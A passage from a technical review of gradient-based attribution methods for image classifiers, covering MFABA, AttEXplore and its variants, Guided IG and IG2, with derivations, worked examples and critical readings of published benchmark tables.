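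2. Take a step that raises the loss.
3. Repeat until the predicted class changes, or until the number of steps reaches a limit (50 in the experiments).
4. Compute one more gradient at the final point, $x_n$.

A feature's score is the part of the rise in loss between $x_0$ and $x_n$ that comes from moving that feature.

Zhu and colleagues prefer an untargeted attack because the nearest boundary may belong to a class that a targeted attack isn't aimed at. But this means the user can't ask why a picture is classified as a koala rather than a polecat. In *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, some of the same researchers (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) show another limitation, which is that each other class influences the attack in proportion to its probability. If a network gives "koala" a probability of 0.90 and two other classes 0.09 and 0.01, the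 attack weights the gradient of the first of these two nine times as heavily as that of the second. MFABA therefore mostly explains the predicted class against its most probable alternatives. Still, when the researchers tried both kinds of attack in a related method, the untargeted one gave better insertion scores.

### From a Taylor expansion to the trapezoid rule

Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the loss at the point $x_j$, and $\Delta_j = x_{j+1} - x_j$ for the step that follows. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after the step as

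$$L(x_{j+1}) \approx L(x_j) + g_j^{\top}\Delta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_j^{\top} H_j\, \Delta_j .$$

The middle term assumes that the slopes stay constant during the step, and the last term corrects for their change. $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it has more than 22 billion entries, which is too many to compute in practice.

MFABA doesn't need the matrix itself, only its product with the step. This product is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, $g_{j+1} - g_j$, and the attack has stored both gradients. Substituting it gives

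$$L(x_{j+1}) - L(x_j) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_j + g_{j+1})^{\top}\Delta_j .$$

Adding up all the steps cancels the intermediate losses and leaves $L(x_n) - L(x_0)$ on the left. The right-hand side splits into one sum per feature, and this sum is the score of feature $i$:

$$\mathrm{MFABA}_i = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(g_{j,i} + g_{j+1,i}\big)\,\big(x_{j+1,i} - x_{j,i}\big).$$

This is the trapezoid rule, which approximates the integral over each step by multiplying the step by the average of the slopes at its two ends. AGI uses only the slope at the start of each step. The 2024 paper warns that MFABA may need a lot of computation because it relies on higher-order derivatives, but the formula contains only first derivatives.

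On the small classifier $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$, take the loss to be minus the logarithm of the positive class's probability. From the input (1,1), an attack that lowers both features by 0.1 at a time goes through these points:

| Point | Loss | Slope in $x_1$ | Slope in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.313 | −0.538 | −0.269 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.403 | −0.664 | −0.332 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.513 | −0.803 | −0.401 |
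| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.644 | −0.950 | −0.475 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.798 | −1.100 | −0.550 |

In the first step, the average slope in $x_1$ is −0.601 and the movement is −0.1, so the step adds 0.060 to the score of $x_1$. After four steps, the two features' scores are 0.324 and 0.162. They add up to 0.485, which matches the rise in the loss to within 0.1%. Using only the slopes at the start of each step would give a total of 0.443, about 9% too low. The correction doesn't change the 2-to-1 split between the features here, because both slopes grow at the same rate, but it can change the split in a deep network.

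IG could benefit from the trapezoid rule too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computes IG exactly by splitting the straight line wherever the network's gradient changes. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the usual approximation, which uses the slope at the start of each interval, was off by 25–45%. The trapezoid rule was more accurate with fewer points, so this part of MFABA's accuracy does not come from adversarial examples.

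Anyone who reimplements MFABA has to check which function's gradients they store, because the minus sign in front of the sum in the pseudocode is right for the class probability $F$, which falls as the loss rises, but wrong for the loss. Zhu and colleagues use the softmax probability instead of the logit, and note that the gradient of the loss is the gradient of $F$ multiplied by $-1/F$. This factor changes the scores, although they treat it as harmless because it doesn't change the line along which the attack moves. If the gradients of $F$ are equally steep, a step at a probability of 0.45 counts twice as much as a step at 0.9 when the gradients of the loss are used.

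### Sharp and smooth steps

The attack can turn a gradient into a step in two ways:

$$\mathrm{smooth}(g) = \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \mathrm{sharp}(g) = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

If one pixel has a slope of 0.01 and another a slope of 0.71, a smooth step moves both equally far, while a sharp step moves the second 71 times as far. On the small classifier, smooth steps therefore split the credit 2 to 1, as AGI does, and small sharp steps split it 4 to 1, as BIG does.

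The two kinds of step also differ in length. Before the attack multiplies the step by the learning rate, a sharp step always has length 1, while a smooth step on a 224-by-224 colour picture has length 388 if no slope is exactly zero. The paper lists a single learning rate of 0.01, but the two variants would need very different rates to reach the boundary in a similar number of steps.

Both variants produce almost entirely positive scores for the rise in loss, because the attack moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss. A score can turn negative only if a feature's slope changes sign during a step and becomes steeper than before. AGI has this limitation in two-class models, but MFABA has it with any number of classes because it measures changes in the same function that guides the attack.

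The lack of signs may explain some poor results on text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested MFABA in *ABE*, a software toolkit for attribution, on two networks that judge whether film reviews are favourable. Its deletion scores were 0.52 and 0.57, against about 0.10 for IG, and AGI did worse than MFABA. Without signs, a method can rank the word "dull" near the top for a review that the network calls favourable. Deleting that word makes the network more confident, but the test gives better scores when confidence falls.

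Because MFABA steers by the function being explained, it avoids unfair splits between interchangeable features wherever the gradient exists. AGI can produce such splits when there are three or more classes. Zhu and colleagues say that MFABA also satisfies sensitivity, but like AGI it can fail that requirement, because its path need not be monotone.

### Aggressive samples and the case against straight paths

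Zhu and colleagues call a point $x'$ aggressive if it lies close to the input and has a higher loss:

$$L(x') > L(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - x'\|_p < \varepsilon .$$

A small enough step along the gradient raises the loss, so the points on the attack's path should all be aggressive. On a straight line between the input and an adversarial example, however, the loss can dip below its starting value, and BIG then includes gradients from points where the network is more confident than it was at the input. Zhu and colleagues argue that these non-aggressive points miss the key features and distort the attribution.

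The paper's evidence is a set of heatmaps made with and without the non-aggressive points. According to the paper, the maps without them look better, but it reports neither scores for this comparison nor how common such points are on BIG's paths. There are none on the small classifier, since the loss rises all the way from the input to the boundary.

Removing these points also may not make an attribution more accurate. A dip in the loss starts and ends at the input's own loss, so cutting it out leaves the total unchanged. But if one feature lowers the loss by 0.2 during the dip and another raises it by 0.2, cutting out the dip erases both effects, even though they are real properties of the network.

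The 2024 paper makes almost the opposite objection to the points on an attack's path, arguing that after two or more steps the picture may no longer support the original prediction, and that gradients from such points bias the scores. The paper counts a point as outside the data distribution if the network's decision there differs from its decision at the input. By that definition, the objection hardly applies to MFABA, which stops as soon as the class changes, so only the last point on its path can be outside the distribution.

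Zhu and colleagues also offer two approximations that treat the attack's points as if they lay on a straight line. MFABA-norm places each point according to the share of the total path length covered so far. If three steps have lengths 1, 1 and 2, the points go at ¼, ½ and 1. MFABA-cosine places each point according to how far it has advanced towards the adversarial example, so a sideways step doesn't move the point along the line. The resulting heatmaps resemble BIG's with less noise, though this comparison is again visual. Because the gradients come from the attack's actual points rather than the straight line, the scores from these versions may not add up to the change in loss.

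### Error rates

To test the second-order term, Zhu and colleagues compared MFABA with a first-order version that uses only the gradient at the start of each step:

| Dataset and network | First-order version | MFABA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.02058 | 0.01165 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.2613 | 0.01165 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.10221 | 0.04192 |

The paper defines the error rate as the absolute value of the summed scores divided by the true change in loss, but the values in the table make sense as deviations of that ratio from 1. They can't be the ratio itself, because a perfect attribution would then have an error rate of 1, and a value of 0.01165 would mean that the scores covered only about 1% of the change. If they are deviations, the second-order term cuts the error by 43% on ImageNet, 96% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100.

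MFABA's error rates on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 agree to five decimal places, although the networks and images are different, so one of them may be a copying mistake. The general improvement is still believable, since the trapezoid rule is normally more accurate than a first-order sum. But the error rate only measures how close the scores are to being complete, and scores can sum to the right total even when they are assigned to the wrong pixels.

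### Speed

Zhu and colleagues report that the attack typically takes 3 to 10 steps, compared with 30 to 200 points for IG. Their range for IG is reasonable, since 128 points were enough for an ImageNet classifier in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021). An attack of $n$ steps needs only $n + 1$ gradients, and MFABA then computes the attribution by multiplying and adding stored numbers. BIG can't save work this way because it needs new gradients along its straight line.

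On a single graphics card, the methods processed this many images per second:

| Dataset and network | MFABA | IG | BIG | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 6.8 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 40.0 | 10.4 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 137.0 | 24.6 | 1.35 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 162.7 | 24.3 | 1.36 | 0.15 |

The speed-up of more than 101 times claimed in the abstract comes from comparing MFABA with BIG on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, MFABA was 139 times as fast as BIG and 181 times as fast as AGI, but less than 8 times as fast as IG. These figures also reflect memory use, because each method processed as many images at once as the hardware allowed, and MFABA could handle larger batches.

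MFABA's speed lead over IG was not consistent in the *ABE* tests. On ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues measured 8.8 images per second for MFABA, 11.9 for IG, 0.13 for BIG and 0.06 for AGI. IG was also faster on Inception-v3 and VGG16, while MFABA was faster on two transformer networks. MFABA is therefore much faster than BIG and AGI, but whether it is faster than IG depends on the network and the settings.

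### Insertion and deletion scores

The MFABA paper reports these scores on ImageNet networks, with sharp steps for MFABA. Each cell gives insertion first and then deletion:

| Network | IG | BIG | AGI | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.322 / 0.045 | 0.484 / 0.056 | 0.463 / 0.059 | 0.541 / 0.063 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.147 / 0.030 | 0.291 / 0.049 | 0.370 / 0.038 | 0.324 / 0.057 |
| VGG16 | 0.097 / 0.025 | 0.227 / 0.039 | 0.291 / 0.032 | 0.286 / 0.041 |

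MFABA has the best insertion score on Inception-v3 but trails AGI on the other two networks. Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable given the extra speed. Its deletion scores are the worst in the table on all three networks. It leads on a third measure, which tracks the network's accuracy as more of the picture's information becomes available, though on ResNet-50 the margin over IG is only 0.003.

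Smooth steps score almost the same as sharp ones, with insertion scores at most 0.005 lower. According to the formulas, if the slopes hardly change during the attack, a smooth step gives each feature a score proportional to the size of its slope, and a sharp step gives a score proportional to the square of its slope, so both rank the pixels in the same order. The insertion and deletion tests use only this order, which may explain the similar results.

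The plain gradient gives the same order when its signs are ignored, so a short attack may add little to a single gradient. In the 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues repeated the MFABA paper's insertion test on Inception-v3 and got 0.533 for the plain gradient and 0.538 for MFABA, with similarly small gaps on ResNet-50 and VGG16. The MFABA paper had reported only 0.279 for the plain gradient, which seemed to show that the attack adds a lot. In the *ABE* tests on object detection, the plain gradient scored slightly better than MFABA on both insertion and deletion and was 38 times as fast.

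## AttEXplore: adversarial examples that cross the boundaries of several models

AGI and MFABA both depend on where an attack crosses the decision boundary of the model they explain. AttEXplore, the next method from the group behind MFABA, is meant to reduce this dependence. It uses ideas from transferable attacks, which are designed to find adversarial examples that also fool other models.

*AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that most training examples lie far from the decision boundary, which leaves the boundary's exact position inaccurate. An attack may cross it at an accidental irregularity that another network, trained on the same pictures, doesn't have. An example that fools several networks has more likely changed something they all rely on, so Zhu and colleagues expect it to mark a more general boundary and give a better attribution.

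But an attribution is supposed to explain one particular model. If that model relies on an accident of its training, a faithful explanation should show this, and a more general boundary might hide it.

AttEXplore looks for adversarial examples that cross the boundaries of several models, but it runs only the model it explains. It alters the input picture to imitate the effect of changing that model's parameters.

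### Altering the picture instead of the parameters

Zhu and colleagues justify this substitution with a linear model, $y = w^{\top}x$. With weights (1,2) and input (3,4), the output is 11. Setting either the first weight or the first input to zero lowers the output to 8. They conclude that exploring inputs is "to some extent consistent" with exploring parameters.

The argument also works for the first layer of a deep network. Let $W$ and $b$ be that layer's weights and biases, $M$ a matrix that rescales or mixes the pixels, and $n$ some added noise. Then

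$$W(Mx + n) + b = (WM)\,x + (b + Wn).$$

Altering the picture has the same effect on the network's output as keeping the original picture and changing only the first layer's weights and biases. But separately trained networks differ in every layer, so the argument gives no reason to think that an altered picture shows how another trained network would behave.

The equivalence also holds only for outputs, but attribution needs gradients. In the linear example, setting the first weight to zero changes the gradient from (1,2) to (0,2), while setting the first input to zero leaves it at (1,2). AttEXplore takes the gradient with respect to the altered picture, so it computes the original network's gradient at that picture, which isn't the same as the gradient of an altered network at the original picture.

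### One step of AttEXplore

Each step starts from the current picture $x^t$ and uses $N$ altered copies of it, 20 by default:

1. Add random noise to each copy. Its size is $\epsilon/255$, where $\epsilon$ is a setting called the perturbation rate.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies).
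3. Multiply the strength of each frequency by a random number that averages 1.
4. Transform the copy back into pixels.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss at each copy, and average the gradients to get $\bar g^{\,t}$.
6. Take the signed step $\Delta x^t = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g^{\,t})$, which moves every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
7. Multiply each pixel's step by its average gradient, and add the result to its score.

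For a picture with only two pixels, the transform amounts to taking their average and half their difference. If the pixels are 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and half the difference is 0.1. Multiplying the average by 1.1 and half the difference by 0.5 gives 0.77 and 0.05, so the new pixels are 0.72 and 0.82. The altered copy is brighter and has less contrast.

The published settings leave some doubt about how strong this alteration is. Zhu and colleagues list a standard deviation of 16 for the random multipliers, but multipliers that varied this much would destroy the picture. When Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues reimplemented the method in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), they used 16/255, so most of their multipliers lie between 0.94 and 1.06.

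Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input can pick up a bend in the model before the path reaches it. The small classifier with the extra ReLU has gradient (2,1) when $x_2$ is above 0.9 and (2,6) when it is below. If the noise turns the input (1,1) into two copies, (1, 1.2) and (1, 0.8), the average of their gradients is (2, 3.5). The second feature now ranks above the first, as it does at the nearest boundary.

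However, the scores no longer satisfy completeness. A step that lowers both features by 0.05 gives them scores of 0.1 and 0.175 for the fall in the logit. These add up to 0.275, but the logit falls by only 0.15. Zhu and colleagues derive completeness by treating the average gradient as the gradient at $x^t$. Yavari and colleagues point out that completeness therefore holds only approximately, and that the derivation doesn't establish sensitivity either.

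On the original small classifier, $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$, the logit's gradient is (2,1) at every copy, so AttEXplore still divides the credit 2 to 1, as AGI does.

### The path compared with a targeted attack

AGI attacks one target class at a time. If the target is "polecat", a picture of a koala may pass through the regions of several other classes first, and AGI keeps collecting gradients until the picture reaches the polecat region. Zhu and colleagues argue that these detours bias the attribution and waste computation. AttEXplore uses an untargeted attack, which only has to move the picture out of the koala region.

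AttEXplore's formulas contain no rule for stopping at the decision boundary. The method takes a fixed number of steps, 10 by default, whereas MFABA stops as soon as the class changes. AttEXplore can therefore keep collecting gradients after crossing the first boundary, and possibly after crossing several.

The two methods also differ in how they score a step. AGI steers with the gradient of the false class and scores with the gradient of the predicted class. AttEXplore uses the same average gradient for both, and a number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value. The score of pixel $j$ is therefore

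$$A_j = \eta \sum_t \big|\bar g_j^{\,t}\big| .$$

Scores cannot be negative, regardless of the number of classes. The path affects the scores only by determining where the next gradients are measured. After a single step, AttEXplore ranks the pixels almost the same way SmoothGrad would if it ignored signs, because both methods average gradients over noisy copies of the image.

The missing signs seem to make AttEXplore perform worse on text, as they did for MFABA. In the *ABE* tests on film reviews, Zhu and colleagues measured deletion scores, where lower is better, of 0.48 and 0.63 for AttEXplore on two networks, compared with about 0.10 for IG.

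### Results on ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues tested AttEXplore on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Each cell gives insertion first and then deletion:

| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.227 / 0.028 | 0.114 / 0.025 | 0.070 / 0.017 | 0.346 / 0.051 |
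| Plain gradient | 0.397 / 0.042 | 0.256 / 0.048 | 0.209 / 0.032 | 0.373 / 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.301 / 0.023 | 0.236 / 0.020 | 0.142 / 0.015 | 0.428 / 0.035 |
| BIG | 0.356 / 0.038 | 0.227 / 0.042 | 0.176 / 0.030 | 0.422 / 0.093 |
| AGI | 0.424 / 0.044 | 0.380 / 0.047 | 0.259 / 0.032 | 0.425 / 0.069 |
| AttEXplore | 0.473 / 0.030 | 0.420 / 0.029 | 0.319 / 0.023 | 0.470 / 0.062 |

AttEXplore has the best insertion score on all four networks. On Inception-v3 it scores 0.4732, against 0.4243 for AGI. It also has a better deletion score than AGI on all four, which MFABA does not. SmoothGrad has better deletion scores than AttEXplore on every network. Grad-CAM, an older method that uses a network's internal layers to highlight coarse regions, nearly matches AttEXplore's insertion score on VGG16, at 0.317, but its deletion score is much worse.

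The AttEXplore paper also measures infidelity, the gap between the effect that the scores predict for a change to the picture and the actual effect on the model's output, so lower is better. Its claim that AttEXplore is the most faithful method on this test holds only for Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. On VGG16, AttEXplore scores 0.600, while BIG scores 0.498 and the plain gradient 0.499.

The speed results are harder to believe. Zhu and colleagues report 47.3 pictures per second for AttEXplore, 19.7 for IG and 0.88 for AGI. With 10 steps and 20 copies, AttEXplore needs 200 gradients per picture, so its reported speed implies nearly 9,500 gradients per second. AGI uses up to 800 gradients per picture, so its speed implies at most about 700 gradients per second on the same machine.

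Later measurements fit the gradient counts better. Yavari and colleagues timed AttEXplore at 0.29 seconds per picture on VGG16 and AGI at 1.07 seconds, so AttEXplore was 3.7 times as fast. In the *ABE* tests on Inception-v3, AttEXplore processed 0.07 pictures per second, compared with 0.04 for AGI and 6.83 for IG. AttEXplore is therefore probably faster than AGI and much slower than IG.

### Which parts of the method matter

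Zhu and colleagues varied one setting at a time, with 20 copies, 10 steps and a perturbation rate of 16 as the fixed values. The insertion scores at the two ends of each range were:

| Setting | Range | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, $N$ | 1 to 60 | 0.454 to 0.468 | 0.384 to 0.404 | 0.292 to 0.311 |
| Steps | 1 to 30 | 0.424 to 0.466 | 0.347 to 0.403 | 0.265 to 0.309 |
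| Perturbation rate, $\epsilon$ | 1 to 48 | 0.459 to 0.473 | 0.397 to 0.420 | 0.298 to 0.319 |

More copies help a little, but they make the deletion scores slightly worse, raising them from 0.028 to 0.034 on Inception-v3. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless describe the effect as a general improvement. Most of the benefit of extra steps comes early. Five steps give 0.462 on Inception-v3, and going from 10 to 30 adds only 0.002.

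With a single step, AttEXplore scores 0.4236 on Inception-v3, nearly the same as AGI's 0.4243. A single step follows no path, because all 20 gradients come from altered copies of the original picture. On this network, averaging the gradients and ignoring signs is enough to match AGI without any adversarial example.

Altering the copies seems to matter more than using many of them. A version called NoAttack, apparently without the alterations, scored 0.396 on Inception-v3, about the same as the plain gradient. The full method scored 0.464 with the same settings. Using one altered copy per step instead of 20 gave 0.454, keeping more than four fifths of the improvement over NoAttack. The same holds for ResNet-50 and VGG16.

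A larger perturbation rate improves the insertion score on all three networks, and 48, the largest value tested, gives the best result. This fits poorly with the paper's aim of finding minimal alterations that cross the boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise at $\epsilon = 48$ has a standard deviation of 0.19, which is easy to see. The experiments do not show whether a larger value would do better.

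These results fit a simpler explanation, that the noise smooths the gradient. Larger perturbations would then help because they smooth more, whether or not the attack's endpoint would fool another network. Zhu and colleagues report no transfer rates, so their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also tried replacing the frequency alterations with other transferable attacks. An attack that carries over part of its previous gradients as momentum scored 0.398 on Inception-v3, hardly better than NoAttack, while one that uses rescaled copies of the image scored 0.442.

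### AttEXplore++

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, took this comparison further. They kept the rule for adding up scores but obtained the gradients from nine different attacks. AttEXplore++ is the name for whichever attack works best on a given network, and two attacks did best:

- Momentum Integrated Gradients (MIG) replaces the gradient with IG scores and adds momentum from earlier steps.
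- The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) uses gradients from randomly shifted copies near the current picture.

The table compares them with the original method and with PGD, again with insertion first and deletion second. MaxViT-T is a second vision transformer.

| Network | AttEXplore | With PGD | With MIG | With GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.461 / 0.029 | 0.407 / 0.039 | 0.534 / 0.050 | 0.497 / 0.042 |
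| ResNet-50 | 0.412 / 0.031 | 0.302 / 0.032 | 0.435 / 0.037 | 0.438 / 0.035 |
| VGG16 | 0.303 / 0.021 | 0.242 / 0.023 | 0.349 / 0.024 | 0.326 / 0.024 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.588 / 0.129 | 0.540 / 0.218 | 0.525 / 0.300 | 0.636 / 0.176 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.472 / 0.061 | 0.367 / 0.101 | 0.498 / 0.080 | 0.410 / 0.056 |

Choosing the better attack for each network raises insertion by 5–16% but makes deletion 14–72% worse on all five networks. MIG does worse than the original AttEXplore on MaxViT-T, and GRA does worse on ViT-B/16, so neither attack is a safe default. The choice also appears to be based on the same images as the final scores, which would somewhat exaggerate the gains.

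Zhu and colleagues conclude that attributions improve as attacks become more transferable, but their results only partly support this. They class PGD as a traditional attack, yet on MaxViT-T it scores higher on insertion than six of the seven transferable attacks, including MIG. A structure-preserving attack from 2023 does worse than PGD on all five networks. Like the first paper, theirs gives no transfer rates to compare with the attribution scores.

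MIG also brings back the need to choose a baseline, which adversarial methods were supposed to remove. The attack uses IG scores, which require a baseline, and the formula in the paper doesn't specify which one. The best results on Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 therefore depend on somebody's choice of baseline.

The AttEXplore++ paper also tests how the settings affect the scores. Changing the random seed had little effect, which is reassuring for a method with so much noise. But raising the perturbation rate from 8 to 24 made the original AttEXplore worse on the three convolutional networks, where the first paper had found an improvement. For GRA, the insertion score rose with the size of the random shifts on every network, and the largest size tested was again the best.

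### Later tests

The group's newer methods score higher than AttEXplore on insertion. In the 2025 *ABE* tests, Zhu and colleagues reported insertion scores on Inception-v3 of 0.619 for AttEXplore, 0.646 for Local Attribution and 0.723 for Iterative Search Attribution. AttEXplore had the best deletion score of the three on every network except ViT-B/16, where Local Attribution was slightly better. On object detection, AttEXplore scored 0.651 on insertion, compared with 0.632 for the plain gradient, but took about nine minutes per picture, over 200 times as long.

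Researchers in Vienna have tested the method independently. Yavari, Schmoll and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification*, applied it to two networks that look for signs of disease in scans of the retina. On 50 scans from each dataset, AttEXplore and AGI were close:

| Task | AttEXplore | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the retina | 0.868 / 0.640 | 0.877 / 0.600 |
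| Diabetic eye disease | 0.938 / 0.680 | 0.901 / 0.658 |

This similarity makes sense because both methods add up absolute slopes and each network has only two classes, so an attack on the predicted class also targets the other one. The main remaining differences are AttEXplore's altered copies and its use of the loss instead of the class probability.

The heatmaps differed more than the scores. In scans with disease, AttEXplore highlighted pockets of fluid and abnormal blood vessels more precisely than AGI. But it missed areas without blood flow in a scan where its insertion score was 0.972, so Yavari and colleagues warn against treating a high score as proof of clinical relevance. They also found that the heatmaps were sensitive to the methods' settings. AttEXplore has five settings and AGI has three.

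The other Vienna study, *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, confirmed that AttEXplore scores better than AGI on insertion for five ImageNet networks, although AGI had better deletion scores on ResNet-50 and VGG16. Yavari and colleagues then changed how the method alters frequencies. They split each picture's spectrum into a low band, which holds 90% of the energy (not counting the average brightness), and a high band with the rest. They multiply the low band by a setting $\alpha$ and the high band by $1 - \alpha$.

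Using the best fixed $\alpha$ for each network raised the insertion score by 15.4% on MaxViT-T and by 4–6% on three other networks, but left it unchanged on Inception-v3. Switching off the split gave scores within 0.003 of AttEXplore's, so the gains come from the weighting. Yavari and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the test pictures, but neighbouring values also beat AttEXplore on the four networks that improved.

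The best values of $\alpha$ alter the copies substantially and differ between networks. On MaxViT-T the best value is 0.1, which cuts the low frequencies to about a tenth of their strength and leaves mostly edges and texture. On VGG16 and ViT-B/16 it is 0.8, which removes most of the fine detail. The worst choice of $\alpha$ lowers the insertion score by 19–36% compared with the best. AttEXplore needs no baseline image, but the user still has to choose how to alter the copies.

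## Guided IG, IG2 and Self-Guided IG: paths shaped by the model

Guided IG, IG2 and Self-Guided IG also use the model to shape the path, but they differ in what the user has to choose. The user still chooses a baseline for Guided IG and an example from another class for IG2, while Self-Guided IG requires neither.

### Guided IG: small gradients first

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), aimed to reduce noise, meaning scores on pixels unrelated to the predicted class. They trace part of this noise to IG's straight path. In one example, the model's output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path from a black baseline to the photograph, but the gradients there were still large.

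This can happen because the contributions of different pixels cancel out. Suppose a small step along the line changes two background pixels, and one raises the output by 0.2 while the other lowers it by 0.2. The output stays the same, but the pixels receive scores of 0.2 and −0.2 for that step. Later steps could offset these scores, but the researchers found that gradients at different points on the line tend to be similar, so the scores build up.

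They therefore want a path $\gamma$ that keeps the total size of all contributions small:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha .$$

By completeness, this measure is at least as large as the change in output between the baseline and the input, and the two are equal only if no contribution has the opposite sign to that change. A feature that really counts against the predicted class therefore increases the measure, just as an artefact does.

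Finding the best path would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that haven't yet reached their values in the input, pick the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring signs.
3. Move only those features towards their values in the input, and add each one's slope times its movement to its score.
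4. Repeat until every feature matches the input.

Guided IG moves each feature in only one direction, so it satisfies sensitivity, which AGI and MFABA can violate. It also preserves symmetry, because its rule moves interchangeable features together when their values are equal.

The rule can still split credit in odd ways. For $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the two features move together and get ½ each. If the input is (1, 1.01) instead, the slope in $x_2$ is slightly smaller just after the baseline, so $x_2$ moves to 1.01 while $x_1$ is still almost zero. That movement barely changes the output, so $x_1$ gets almost all the credit when it moves. IG would give each feature 0.505. The output does depend on $x_2$, and the slope in $x_2$ was small only because $x_1$ was still near zero. The effect may be milder in a photograph, where thousands of pixels move at each step.

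The path can also move far from the straight line, into images unlike those the network was trained on. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by making the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. More anchors make the result more like IG.

### The baseline in Guided IG

Guided IG has the same blind spot as IG: with a black baseline, black pixels still score zero.

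Kapishnikov and colleagues tested three baselines: black, an average over black and white, and an average over two random images. They measured how well the scores separate the pixels that human annotators had marked from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Images | Method | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
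| Open Images | IG | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Open Images | Guided IG | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Retina photographs | IG | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retina photographs | Guided IG | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retina photographs | Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

The paper concludes that Guided IG performs well whatever the baseline. That is fair for ImageNet, but on Open Images its lead over IG shrinks from 0.073 to 0.007 with random baselines. On the retina photographs, Guided IG without anchors falls from 0.619 to chance. Even 0.619 is below the 0.643 scored by a simple edge detector that ignores the network. Anchors fix most of this, but the user then has to choose how many to use.

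Averaging IG over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does for the plain gradient, is another remedy for noise, and it worked better than Guided IG on ImageNet. On the same network, it raised IG's score from 0.655 to 0.773, compared with 0.712 for Guided IG alone. Combining the averaging with Guided IG and 20 anchors gave 0.795.

### IG2: stepping towards an example of another class

IG2 gets both its path and its starting point from the model, with the help of a reference, which is an example that belongs to a different class from the input. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, search for a change to the input that makes the network represent it like the reference. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the values in the network's last hidden layer, $x^r$ for the reference and $\delta$ for the change. The objective is

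$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x^r)\|_2^2 .$$

The search starts at the input, $x^{(0)} = x$, and takes $k$ steps of fixed length $\eta$ down the gradient of this distance:

$$x^{(j+1)} = x^{(j)} - \eta\,\frac{g^{(j)}}{\|g^{(j)}\|_2}, \qquad g^{(j)} = \nabla_x \big\|\varphi(x^{(j)}) - \varphi(x^r)\big\|_2 .$$

The last point becomes the starting point for the attribution, and the route to it, travelled in reverse, becomes the integration path. If $f$ is the output for the predicted class, the score of feature $i$ is

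$$\mathrm{IG2}_i = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\partial f(x^{(j)})}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\eta\, g_i^{(j)}}{\|g^{(j)}\|_2}.$$

Each term in IG2 multiplies two gradients, hence the name. The first measures how much the feature affects the predicted class, and the second measures how much changing the feature would bring the picture closer to the reference. A feature scores highly only if both are large. The score is positive if moving the feature towards the reference class lowers the output for the predicted class.

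AGI used gradients from another class three years before IG2, though Zhuo and Ge believe that IG2 is the first path method to do so. Unlike AGI, IG2 aims at one particular example instead of a class probability, and it doesn't stop at the decision boundary.

IG2 also has no limit on how far the picture may change. On ImageNet, the researchers used 500 steps of length 1,024, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Each step is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2. They found that short steps give cleaner but incomplete heatmaps, while long steps cover the object but add noise.

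The IG2 paper argues that the endpoint stays close to real pictures of the reference class, unlike an ordinary adversarial example. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires a similar hidden representation. GANMEX, the earlier method that generates a baseline from another class, includes a separate term for realism.

### Which properties IG2 keeps

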